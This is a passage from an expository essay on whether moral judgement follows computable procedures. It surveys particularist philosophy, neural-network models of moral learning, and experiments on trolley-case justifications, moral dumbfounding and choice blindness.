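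An obvious candidate is a computer program, since programs can combine simple clauses into complicated conditions. Engineers already write "smart contracts", agreements that a computer carries out automatically. But these contracts work badly in situations their authors did not foresee, and mistakes have cost millions of dollars. Human agreements often leave room for judgement on purpose. The US Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches without defining the word, which lets courts apply the ban to technology its authors could not have imagined.

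The commentators therefore propose that the mind represents contracts as probabilistic programs, which can include uncertain quantities and calculate how likely each possibility is. For the granola bar, the contract might permit taking one if the owner would probably agree. The program could simulate 100 versions of the colleague, some hungrier or more generous than others, and count how many agree. If 90 agree when the drawer is full and 40 agree when only one bar is left, a threshold of 80 would permit taking the bar in the first case and forbid it in the second. The same clause would also cover a drawer with three bars in it.

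A proposal like this would turn resource-rational contractualism into an algorithm in the strong sense, with representations and steps that researchers could look for. It would also give them a way to measure mental effort, since imagining 100 colleagues takes longer than imagining ten. But programs can express almost any procedure, including Mikhail's rules and Cushman's stored values, so writing the agreement theory as a program doesn't support it over its rivals. To test it, someone would have to write a particular program and compare its verdicts, errors and timing with those of real people.

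## The view that moral judgement does not run on rules

Mikhail's rules, Cushman's stored values and Levine's imagined negotiations are all procedures that a researcher could hope to write down. Some philosophers think that a good moral judge relies on no such procedure, or at least on none that could be stated as a list of principles. If they are right, Mikhail's rules are at best a rough summary of people's verdicts. The implications for machines are less clear, since a computer can run procedures that contain no principles.

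### McDowell on what a kind person knows

In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) compares virtue to perception. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and what she notices is reason enough to act. Suppose she misses a party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends and her awareness that this one needs comforting make sense of what she did. But she had other concerns, and other facts about the evening could have led her to act on those instead. A full explanation has to cover why the friend's trouble stood out for her.

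A fixed ranking of concerns would explain it, but McDowell denies that anyone could draw one up before knowing every situation that might arise. He holds that morality is uncodifiable, meaning that however subtle a moral code someone wrote, they would meet cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong to them, even though they had not changed their mind.

McDowell also rejects the idea that a virtuous person always adds up reasons. In Crockett's model, the dislike of pushing and the value of the lives saved both count toward a total. On McDowell's account, once a courageous person sees that she must stay, the danger no longer counts as a reason to leave, not even a weak one.

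A sceptic will suspect that someone who judges without a formula is either guessing or using a formula she can't state. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Nothing he wrote or said earlier rules this out, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits more than one rule. Yet we are confident that people won't do it. McDowell argues that this confidence rests on a shared human sense of what counts as similar, and that imagining a mental mechanism containing the rule gives us no further reason for it. If even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of similarity, then moral judgement isn't less rational because it depends on one more obviously.

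The reply is better than the case for uncodifiability itself. McDowell thinks the thesis should be plausible "to an unprejudiced eye", but he does not take a serious code and show where it fails. The number series can't fill that gap, because even the simplest machine can add 2. If the example showed that moral judgement can't be computed, it would show the same of addition. McDowell doesn't claim this, and he even allows that a scientist could have good physiological grounds for expecting the pupil to continue the series correctly.

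### Dancy on reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's particularism is the view that moral thought can be perfectly rational without moral principles. He summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*. His main argument is that reasons are holistic, meaning that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count for nothing in another, or even count against the act. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that meddles in private life. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it for a torturer at work.

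Dancy thinks that even contributory principles fail. These principles specify only whether a feature counts for or against an action. The philosopher W. D. Ross had argued for one in 1930, that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, although something weightier may count against. Ross's principle therefore allows that people sometimes ought to break their promises. Dancy objects that if someone has promised not to keep her next three promises, it is hard to say that her next promise gives her the usual reason to keep it.

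A defender of principles can write the exceptions into the principle. A promise then counts in favour of an act provided that the act is not immoral, that nobody extracted the promise by threats, and so on. Mikhail's definition of battery already has this form, since it excludes contact that the victim consented to or that the law permits. Dancy replies that the added clauses are not reasons. A man returns a borrowed book because he promised to, not because nobody threatened him. The absence of a threat is only an enabling condition, which lets the promise count. This seems right about the man's reasons, but a theory of the procedure has to include everything that affects the verdict, including enabling conditions.

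Holism does not rule out principles either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that the conditions that switch a reason on or off might themselves follow a pattern. Immanuel Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. A single principle then covers how the significance of happiness varies. Dancy answers that principles would then be "cosmic accidents", but a mind or a machine could follow even an accidental pattern.

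Dancy also denies that people need principles to be predictable. A review of his 2004 book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with two imaginary people. Gerry is predictable because he accepts certain principles, and Patty because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. The comparison is fair to Dancy, but it doesn't explain how Patty assesses reasons reliably.

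### Moral expertise as a skill

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an applied mathematician, thought that people acquire moral ability the same way they learn to drive or play chess. A novice driver follows rules that anyone can apply, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience she starts to use cues that are harder to define, such as the sound of the engine. Later she sees at once what matters on the road but still has to decide what to do. An expert responds without having to decide. Similarly, a child might learn never to lie, then pick up some exceptions, and finally become an adult who tells the truth or a kind lie as the situation requires.

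The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg placed reasoning from universal principles at the top of moral development. The Dreyfus brothers thought this was backwards, because beginners need rules and experts deliberate mainly when a situation is unfamiliar. They also believed an expert who has to explain a decision will tend to recite the rules she learned as a beginner, which no longer guide her.

Their best-known evidence comes from chess. They had an International Master play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. One player is a small sample, but the result suggests that strong play does not require conscious calculation, though it is not evidence against unconscious calculation.

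In *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, Allman and Woodward (2008) give an example closer to moral life. A novice nurse thought the premature baby she was looking after was stable, though the baby was a little lethargic and her temperature had dropped but was still normal. An experienced nurse thought the baby "just looked funny", noticed her mottled skin and rounded belly, and told the doctor that the baby was in serious trouble. The baby was developing an infection that would probably have killed her. The novice had seen several of the same signs but had not put them together. Allman and Woodward think the expert's learning was probably implicit, so she could not have given the novice a rule that reproduced her judgement.

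Nurses learn this way because later tests show whether they were right. Moral learners rarely get such an independent check. Someone who tells a comforting lie finds out whether her friend was grateful, but not whether the lie was permissible. Other people's approval or anger can still train her responses, but she may only be learning to judge as her neighbours do. That would be a reason to doubt the expert's authority, but the psychological account could still be right, since it has to explain how people reach bad verdicts as well as good ones.

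### Churchland on learned patterns

Paul Churchland's essay *Rules* begins by arguing from animal behaviour that rules, in the literal sense, are not the basis of morality. Such rules need a language to express them, and no other social animal has a language capable of this. Yet chimpanzees, wolves and lions live in complex social orders that the adults must respect and the young must learn. The argument counts against the idea that moral knowledge consists of sentences people could recite. Mikhail's view is unaffected, because he never assumed that people could put their rules into words.

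Churchland's alternative is a neural network, a system of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, known as weights. A case enters the network as a set of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of the connections, adds them up, and passes on a result. During training, a learning procedure adjusts the weights after each mistake until the answers improve. Similar cases, such as examples of cruelty, come to produce similar patterns of activity. The network classifies a new case by the familiar pattern it most resembles. Churchland thinks that moral education changes the connections in a child's brain in broadly this way.

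A tiny network shows how this can happen without a fixed contribution from each feature. Suppose that it judges whether to make a remark, and that the inputs F and O are 1 if the remark is funny and offensive respectively, and 0 otherwise. A hidden unit h, between input and output, switches from 0 to 1 only when F + O is greater than 1.5. The output is

2F − O − 3h

and a positive score means "go ahead".

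| Remark | h | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither funny nor offensive | 0 | 0 |
| Funny only | 0 | 2 |
| Offensive only | 0 | −1 |
| Funny and offensive | 1 | −2 |

Being funny raises the score of a harmless remark by 2 and lowers the score of an offensive one by 1, perhaps because an insult hurts more when everyone laughs. This is an example of Dancy's holism, since the same feature counts in favour of one remark and against another. Anyone could translate a network this small into rules, but a translation of one with thousands of inputs and millions of weights might be too long to read.

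### Principles that nobody consults

In 2007, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons agreed that people seldom think of a principle when they judge a case, but argued that principles can still play a part in the judgement. They say that a mind has a principle "morphologically" when the principle shapes how the mind works without the mind representing it.

An old-fashioned thermostat, for example, conforms to the rule "heat the room when it is below 18 degrees" without representing the rule or looking it up. It contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a circuit when the temperature falls below 18 degrees, so its conformity to the rule is no coincidence.

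Their main argument relies on the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced it in 1969 as the logical problem of describing what an action changes without listing everything it does not change. Philosophers now also use the name for the more general question of how a finite system finds what is relevant without checking everything it knows.

Moral judgement raises the question constantly. Suppose a man has promised to return his neighbour's drill this afternoon. It matters whether the neighbour is drunk, but not what colour the neighbour's front door is. The colour would matter, though, if they had agreed that a red card on the door means "do not disturb" and the door was also red, because the man couldn't tell whether the card was there. If he knows 1,000 facts about his street, he could check them one by one in 1,000 steps. But facts, like the official's flood measures,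 can matter in combination, and 1,000 facts form more than 166 million groups of three, so a rule about what to ignore won't help if he has to apply it to every group.

Horgan and Timmons conclude that most of what a person knows must affect the verdict without the person retrieving it, because it is already part of the structure of the mind. This fits the nurse's case, and it also explains how someone could truthfully give a principle as her reason without having thought of it at the time.

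However, calling the knowledge morphological places it in the mind's structure without explaining how that structure responds to the red card on the one occasion when it matters. The frame problem is a serious objection to the view that the mind searches a list of facts and rules one by one. It is a weaker objection to computational views in general, since a network's weights can make some inputs count heavily and others hardly at all without a search.

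The position also makes it harder to distinguish Mikhail's view from his opponents'. One mind could represent the ban on battery and apply it, while another could merely be structured so that its judgements conform to the ban. The two minds might be weakly equivalent in Buller's sense, reaching the same verdicts through different intermediate states.

### What a finite learner must have learned

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that particularism makes moral learning a mystery. They begin by noting that our moral verdicts depend on the facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again.

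People learn to apply the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples, and then judge cases they have never met. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, presents Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument that the best explanation is that the learner has recognised something the examples have in common. This common factor may be complicated. One wrong act might involve deceit, another injury and another neglect, so that they share only the property of involving deceit, injury or neglect. But they argue that if wrong acts had no pattern at all in non-moral terms, it would be incredible that people apply the word so consistently.

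Tsu, who defends the particularists, replies that people consistently call two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, "jade". This doesn't help much, because "jadeite or nephrite" is itself a pattern, and an easy one to program. Tsu calls it trivial because it would not amount to a moral principle. That is fair in a debate about principles, but an algorithm could still use such a pattern. Tsu also takes a more troublesome objection from Jay Garfield, which is that if the pattern is enormously complex, it is hard to explain how anyone learns it.

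Dancy gave his own answer in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepts that people learn moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must share a kind of similarity that only a believer in principles could accept. He appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. She proposed that people learn the features of typical birds, which other birds may lack. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy adds a comparison with the word "and", which contributes something different to the meaning of "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". A competent speaker understands all three without needing a core meaning common to them. In the same way, he argues, someone who understands cruelty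 knows a range of differences that it can make.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks all wrong acts must share a feature that a short principle could name. But the learner may still have learned a pattern. Resemblance to typical examples is a pattern, and a computer can measure it. A finite speaker must be able to learn even a range of uses with no common core, or nobody could understand a new sentence containing "and".

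Networks also suggest a reply to Garfield. McDowell complained that if learning meant finding a hidden formula, the pupil would have to make "a leap of divination" from a few examples. Training a network requires no such leap, because it adjusts many weights a little at a time until the network follows a pattern that it never had to formulate. The examples alone don't determine how the network will continue, any more than they did for the pupil who wrote 1004. That also depends on the network's starting state and what it treats as similar. For people, McDowell attributes this to a common human nature and a shared way of life.

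Jackson, Pettit and Smith are therefore probably right that moral learners follow a pattern, and Dancy may still be right that the pattern isn't a principle. Many people on both sides accept that a pattern need not be a principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree that a list matching every possible non-moral description to a verdict would not count as a principle, since most of its contents would be irrelevant and it would explain nothing.

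### Guarini's networks

Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. In work published from 2006, the philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this idea. He trained small networks on short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing them to die, along with a motive or a consequence. Each description was labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The networks processed each description piece by piece, retaining a trace of the earlier pieces. Although Guarini gave them no moral principles, they learned to classify some cases that were not in the training set.

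Guarini did not think this vindicated Dancy, because people also revise their verdicts. They notice that they have judged two similar cases differently, ask what could justify the difference, and change one verdict if they find nothing. He argued that principles explain this process better than classification alone does. He also found it useful to describe the internal states of a trained network in terms of contributory standards, which Ross accepted and Dancy rejects.

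These experiments show that a system can extend moral verdicts to new cases without using a principle, but they are not evidence that people do the same. The networks also did not have to solve the frame problem, because Guarini had already reduced each case to an act and a motive or consequence. Current language models, by contrast, process ordinary prose with its irrelevant details.

### What would put moral judgement beyond computation

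A trained network follows an algorithm because it multiplies, adds and compares in a definite order, whether or not anyone can summarise the result as a moral rule. None of the four views rules out such a procedure. Uncodifiability is about principles that people could write down and apply mechanically, and the small network for judging remarks has holistic reasons built into it. The Dreyfus brothers came to see neural networks as a possible model of skill, although they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had human needs and something like a human body.

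The arguments do challenge the strong claim that the mind reaches verdicts by identifiable steps on mental representations. In Mikhail's model, one representation stands for "the death was a means", and a rule applies to it. In a neural network, the same information may be spread over thousands of units that also carry other information. The network still works in steps, but researchers may find no single state that corresponds to any feature a person would mention.

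Moral judgement is beyond computation only if no finite procedure, however long, could produce a person's verdicts across an unlimited range of cases. Particularists sometimes come close to claiming this. Berker, in *Particular Reasons*, describes them as insisting that "no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles" could account for all the moral truths. He also says they claim that nobody could finitely express how the reasons in a case combine to make an act right or wrong. A computer program is a finite expression, so if that claim were true, no program could work out whether every act is right from the reasons for and against it.

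Dancy's examples can't establish this claim, because each is a counterexample to one particular principle and leaves open whether a longer one would succeed. The claim is also about which acts are right, not about what people judge to be right. Even if no finite procedure got every case right, human beings, with finite brains and a limited education, could still be following one that got many cases wrong. Berker also thinks the claim would undermine particularists' own definition of a reason as something that counts in favour of an act. He argues that this phrase loses its meaning if there is no finite account of how reasons add up to a verdict.

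The physicist Roger Penrose has defended a strong enough premise about mathematics. He argues from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no algorithm could capture human mathematical understanding, though most logicians reject the argument. McDowell, Dancy and the Dreyfus brothers offer no comparable argument about moral verdicts, and Churchland's theory is itself computational.

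## Evidence that people cannot state the principles they follow

People may be unable to describe the procedure that produces their moral verdicts. Psychologists usually investigate this by asking people to justify verdicts they have just given, and the justifications fail in several ways that are easy to confuse. A woman might reliably condemn one kind of act and permit another without being able to say what separates them. She might have no reason for thinking something wrong. Or she might sincerely give a reason that didn't influence her verdict. Only her failure to explain a consistent pattern of verdicts suggests that she follows a principle she doesn't know about.

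An experiment to test whether people can state the principles they follow needs two stages. First, researchers compare people's verdicts on pairs of cases that differ in a single feature, to establish that the feature affects their judgement. Then they ask the same people why they judged the cases differently. Lawrence Kohlberg and his followers assumed that people judge by the principles they cite. They left out the first stage, so they had nothing to check people's explanations against.

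### Three principles compared

Cushman, Young and Hauser, in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), carried out both stages for three principles. They used "principle" to mean only a feature that consistently changes verdicts, whatever mental process lies behind it. The action principle is that causing harm by acting is worse than causing equal harm by failing to act. The intention principle, a simple version of the doctrine of double effect, is that harm is worse as a means than as a side effect. The contact principle is that harm is worse if the agent physically touches the victim.

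Four of their stories involve a runaway boxcar and a man on a footbridge. Evan pulls a lever that drops the man into the boxcar's path, so that his body slows it and five people survive. Frank saves the five by pushing the man instead. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but lets him fall. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there. Comparing Evan with Frank tests the contact principle, with Jeff the action principle, and with Dennis the intention principle.

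The researchers analysed ratings from 332 website visitors, who judged 32 stories on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("obligatory"). The stories formed 18 pairs, six for each principle. Average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. Most differences were modest. Participants rated Evan's act half a point lower than Dennis's and about one point higher than Frank's.

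Participants then saw up to five pairs again, with the two stories side by side and a reminder of which act they had judged more permissible. The researchers asked for justifications only for pairs where the participant's ratings had followed the principle. They classified 526 justifications, each of which could fall into more than one category.

| What the justification contained | Action | Intention | Contact |
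|---|---|---|---|
| A difference that could account for the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| A principle that could not account for them | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Uncertainty about how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| A denial that the cases differed morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| An invented fact or a claim to have answered by mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

A justification counted as successful if it named any factual difference between the paired cases that fitted the person's ratings; philosophical language was not required. In 95% of successful justifications, that difference was the one the researchers were testing. Even so, people successfully justified fewer than a third of their verdicts on the intention pairs.

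Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some people may have rated Evan below Dennis by chance and had no principle to report, which would happen more often where the real effect was small, as it was for most of the intention pairs. But several contact pairs showed equally small effects, and the principles still differed when Cushman and colleagues adjusted for effect size.

The successful justifications are harder to interpret, because someone who compares Evan's and Frank's stories can spot the push without remembering anything about how she judged them, just as an onlooker could. Cushman and colleagues think that people judged the contact pairs by intuition, worked out afterwards what had influenced them, and sometimes disliked what they found. One participant admitted to having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive", and now found that view hard to justify. The same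 could be true of the action pairs, so the 81% does not show that people had consciously reasoned from the action principle.

The researchers accept that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it, so the low figure for the intention pairs is the more informative result. A person who had consciously applied that principle should have been able to state it later in the same session, with both texts in front of her.

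The last row of the table may include confabulation. Some participants said they had clicked the wrong button, or had assumed that a harm would not happen when the story said it would. A few of these explanations were probably true, but honest mistakes should be equally common whichever principle a pair tests. Participants gave such explanations for 9% of the intention and contact pairs they had judged and 5% of the action pairs, so at least some people seem to have invented a mistake when they could find no better explanation.

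### Closely matched trolley cases

Hauser and colleagues tried the same approach on the switch and footbridge cases. They examined justifications from 597 people who had judged it permissible to turn the train but not to push the man. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or added assumptions, such as that a man's body can't stop a train. Of the remaining 330 people, 70% failed to identify any factual difference between the cases that could support their different verdicts. Many cited a gut feeling, or appealed to the number of lives in one case and the wrongness of killing in the other without reconciling the two. People who had read moral philosophy did a little better, with 41% giving a sufficient justification, compared with 27% of the rest.

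Because so many answers were set aside, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 17%, if none of those 267 people could have given a sufficient justification, to about 61%, if all of them could have. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people add assumptions because they can't otherwise explain their judgements, which would put the true figure closer to 17%.

To test whether people could state the doctrine of double effect, the researchers used the loop and man-in-front cases, which differ only in whether hitting the person is a means or a side effect. Separate groups had judged the two cases differently, but when the same people read both in one session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts, presumably because the cases looked almost identical.

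The researchers therefore wrote, on average 20 weeks later, to people who had read only one of the stories and asked them to judge the other. Of the 207 who replied, 68 judged the two cases differently. The researchers discarded 45 of their justifications, which were blank or added assumptions. Of the other 23 people, 20 could not identify the difference between the cases.

This apparent failure of self-knowledge may partly reflect people changing their minds over five months, so some of the 20 may have had no hidden principle to find. The researchers wrote only to those who had condemned the act in the loop case or permitted it in man-in-front, so anyone who changed their answer could only split the cases in the direction the doctrine predicts. They did not count how many others would have split the cases the opposite way. The intention pairs in the 2006 experiment are better evidence because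 participants rated both stories in a single session.

Neither experiment shows what form the hidden principle takes. People might unconsciously apply the doctrine of double effect, as in Mikhail's model, or they might have learned to dislike adopting harmful goals, as Cushman later proposed. Such a dislike could be just as hard to put into words. Cushman and colleagues argue that their results count against a single mechanism for all three principles, because people can state some more easily than others. But one mechanism could respond to the features behind all three principles, and people could work out only afterwards which features had mattered. They would then most easily identify the features that are most obvious in the stories.

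### Moral dumbfounding and social intuitionism

The best-known evidence that people can't justify their verdicts comes from an experiment in 2000, in which Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia about stories of harmless but shocking behaviour. In one story, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark decide to have sex while on holiday in France, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer.

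At first, only 20% of the students said this was OK. The interviewer then played devil's advocate. If a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer pointed to the contraception; if a student mentioned emotional damage, the interviewer replied that nobody had suffered any. By the end, 32% said it was OK. Many of the others had run out of arguments but still insisted it was wrong. Haidt and his co-authors called this moral dumbfounding, which they defined as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

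According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of online lecture notes, the researchers compared the incest story with other stories. In one, Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma, a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. Students were much less likely to say "it's just wrong" about Heinz than about the incest story. This suggests that the students could argue about morality in general, but that something about the incest story made it hard for them to give reasons.

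Haidt drew on this result for his social intuitionist model of 2001. According to the model, a person who reads about Julie and Mark feels a flash of revulsion and knows intuitively that the act is wrong. Conscious reasoning usually starts afterwards and serves mainly to find arguments for the verdict. The model is "social" because these arguments are meant for other people and can change their verdicts by triggering new intuitions in them. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict in private, but thought this was rare.

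Cushman and colleagues object that dumbfounding doesn't reveal a hidden principle. The students' verdicts require only the principle that siblings should not have sex, which the students could state but not justify. By that standard, many people who cited the action principle would also be dumbfounded if an interviewer asked why a harmful act is worse than a harmful omission. Justifications have to stop somewhere, and someone who stops at "incest is wrong" may know exactly which feature of the story led to her verdict.

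### Whether dumbfounded people have reasons

Haidt's interpretation also holds only if the students accepted that the act was harmless. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the siblings keeping their secret, but only 25 for their relationship not suffering and 20 for the act having no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

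Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had. Of the 21 who condemned the act, none changed their verdict. After an interviewer stressed that no harm had occurred or would occur, the average number of harms they selected from a list as reasons fell from 2.0 to 0.3. They even dropped reasons that this argument did not address, such as that the act could have harmed someone. During the interview, 15 of the 21 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong.

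Most of these students met Haidt's standards for being dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said later in the interview that they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could happen, so they had stopped mentioning reasons they still held.

In a final study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who lacked a reason for condemning the act. Fourteen students believed both that the act caused no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these fourteen had condemned Julie and Mark. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her condemnation, another gave up the view that harmless violations are acceptable, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded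 student out of the original 53.

The same study weakens Haidt's claim that disgust produces the verdict. Students who felt more disgust were more likely to condemn the act, but disgust no longer predicted condemnation once the researchers controlled for whether students believed the siblings' relationship would be unharmed.

But people may condemn the act first and then infer the harm from its wrongness, as Cushman's theory of learned values would suggest. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that people would still sincerely believe in the harm and so have a reason for their verdict. This is a good answer to the charge that people have no reasons, but it doesn't address the charge that they give false ones, because a belief inferred from the verdict can't have caused it.

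Other psychologists have suggested that people who accept that nobody came to harm can still object that Julie and Mark took a risk, just as we condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely because he might have killed someone. In one experiment, 329 people read a milder version in which the pair were first cousins. Those who then read about three ways the act could have done harm rated its wrongness 5.0 out of 7 on average, while those who read about three irrelevant alternatives, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France, rated it 4.6. This shows that drawing attention to risk makes people judge slightly more harshly, but it is weaker evidence that people already had the risk in mind when they made their original judgement.

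### Replications and a dispute over what counts as a reason

Haidt's study was famous for years even though it had not passed peer review or been directly repeated, as Cillian McHugh and colleagues noted in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017). They tested two signs of dumbfounding, an admission of having no reason and a bare assertion such as "it's just wrong". In two later studies in the series, 20% and 16% of responses showed dumbfounding if only admissions were counted, and 32% and 24% if assertions were counted as well. The rates also varied between interviews and computer tasks. All of them are far below the 68% of Haidt's students who never accepted the act, though that figure includes everyone who kept condemning it, whether or not they admitted to having no reason.

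Three further studies responded to Royzman's criticism. *Reasons or Rationalisations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2020) argues that a person can endorse a reason that played no part in their decision. In its example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend adds that the beach will be crowded because of a surfing competition, and Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!" Pat accepts the crowd as a reason to stay away, although he had decided not to go before his friend mentioned it.

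The researchers therefore proposed a stricter test, which attributes a verdict to a principle about harm or norms only if the participant both endorsed the principle and had mentioned it without prompting. Participants read the incest story online, along with counterarguments, and then chose one of three responses: there was nothing wrong with the act, it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The table shows how many chose the last response under each criterion for excluding participants who had a reason.

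| People excluded | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Anyone who endorsed either principle (Royzman's test) | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Anyone who both endorsed and mentioned a principle | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |

McHugh and colleagues are right that the principles people endorse are a poor guide to what drives their judgements. In the third study, 125 participants said there was nothing wrong with the act. Yet 66 of them had endorsed at least one of the principles that were supposed to explain why people condemn it, and Royzman's test would exclude those 66 for having a reason to condemn it.

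But the stricter test has the opposite fault. Someone who condemned the act because of its likely harm, but couldn't say so, would count as having no reason. The test rules out unstated reasons by definition, so researchers can't use it to find out whether people have reasons they are unable to state.

In the second and third studies, McHugh and colleagues also tested whether people applied the harm principle consistently, for example by condemning boxing and rugby. Only one of the 111 participants in the second study applied it consistently. This rules out a very general principle against risky activities, which hardly anyone would have proposed. Boxers agree to a familiar danger under public rules, and a person could easily object to the harm that incest does to a family without objecting to sport. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may follow narrower harm principles.

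The two sides draw different conclusions, but their data give similar rates of dumbfounding under the same test. Royzman and colleagues found one dumbfounded person among 53 students, or 1.9%. Applying their test to the largest later sample leaves nine among 502, or 1.8%. The much higher rates come from counting people who endorsed a relevant reason but had not mentioned it, or from dividing by only the people who remained after exclusions. On any of these measures, most people who condemn the act say they can give a reason, so dumbfounding is too uncommon to show that moral verdicts in general lack reasons.

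McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, looked for dumbfounding outside the West, in China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa, and found it in all three samples. According to the *Moral Dumbfounding* notes, the incest story tends to produce it most often in Western samples. In the Chinese sample it was a story about a woman who eats flesh from a corpse donated to her laboratory, and in the other two it was a trolley case. A trolley case isn't disgusting in the way that incest or cannibalism is, so physical revulsion can't be the only cause of dumbfounding.

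Distraction may also make it harder for people to give reasons. Haidt and Björklund reported that a second task increased dumbfounding without changing verdicts. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered study, found that cognitive load can make people less likely to give reasons, although the result for the incest story was inconclusive. Social intuitionism predicts this, since it treats reason-giving as separate work that comes after the verdict. But people who know their reasons might also need their full attention to put them into words.

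### Defending the opposite of one's own answer

These experiments cannot easily prove that a particular justification is false, because nobody has an independent record of what caused the verdict. Choice blindness experiments avoid this problem by secretly changing the choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first one, in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, so those features could not have been why they chose the other face.

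Hall, Johansson and Strandberg did the same with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). Participants filled in a paper survey about general moral principles and current issues in the news. A trick in the survey then reversed two of their answers, so that someone who had agreed with a view appeared to have rejected it. The researchers observed whether participants would endorse and defend the altered answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two, which means that more than 31% missed both. Many argued coherently and unequivocally for the opposite of their original answers.

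Their arguments can't have been the real reasons for their original answers, because those answers took the opposite side. This is stronger evidence that people give false reasons than the invented facts and supposed mistakes in the 2006 experiment. It also means that a fluent, confident justification is not enough to show that someone has observed their own reasoning, because people can produce one for a judgement they never made.

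This doesn't show that people's explanations are usually false. The trick puts participants in an unusual position, because they have to explain an answer they didn't give while a written record suggests they did. Many moral controversies also have good arguments on both sides, and a person who has thought about one may sincerely accept some of each. She could then defend the altered answer with arguments she already accepted, even though they hadn't determined her original answer.

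Hall and colleagues also did not need to identify a principle behind the original answers, so their result is weak evidence about hidden rules. Some participants may have had no settled opinion and marked whichever answer seemed right at the time. Other choice-blindness experiments give this some support. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people can come to prefer an option they had rejected after being tricked into receiving it. If moral opinions shift as easily, a person who defends a reversed answer may be forming a new opinion as she speaks.

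## Evidence that people can report how they decide

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case against introspection in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, as an onlooker might, rather than by observing what caused it. In their experiment with identical items on display, for example, people may have cited an item's features because features are the usual reason for preferring something. Explanations reached this way can still be true, since common beliefs about why people do things are often right. But on their view, even a true explanation is inferred, just as an onlooker's would be.

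That experiment can't show that position influenced any particular person, though, because the preference for the right appears only in the totals. Some people would have taken the right-hand item anyway, and nobody can tell who they were. To test one person's self-knowledge, researchers need to know how that person decided, so they have to observe many of their choices.

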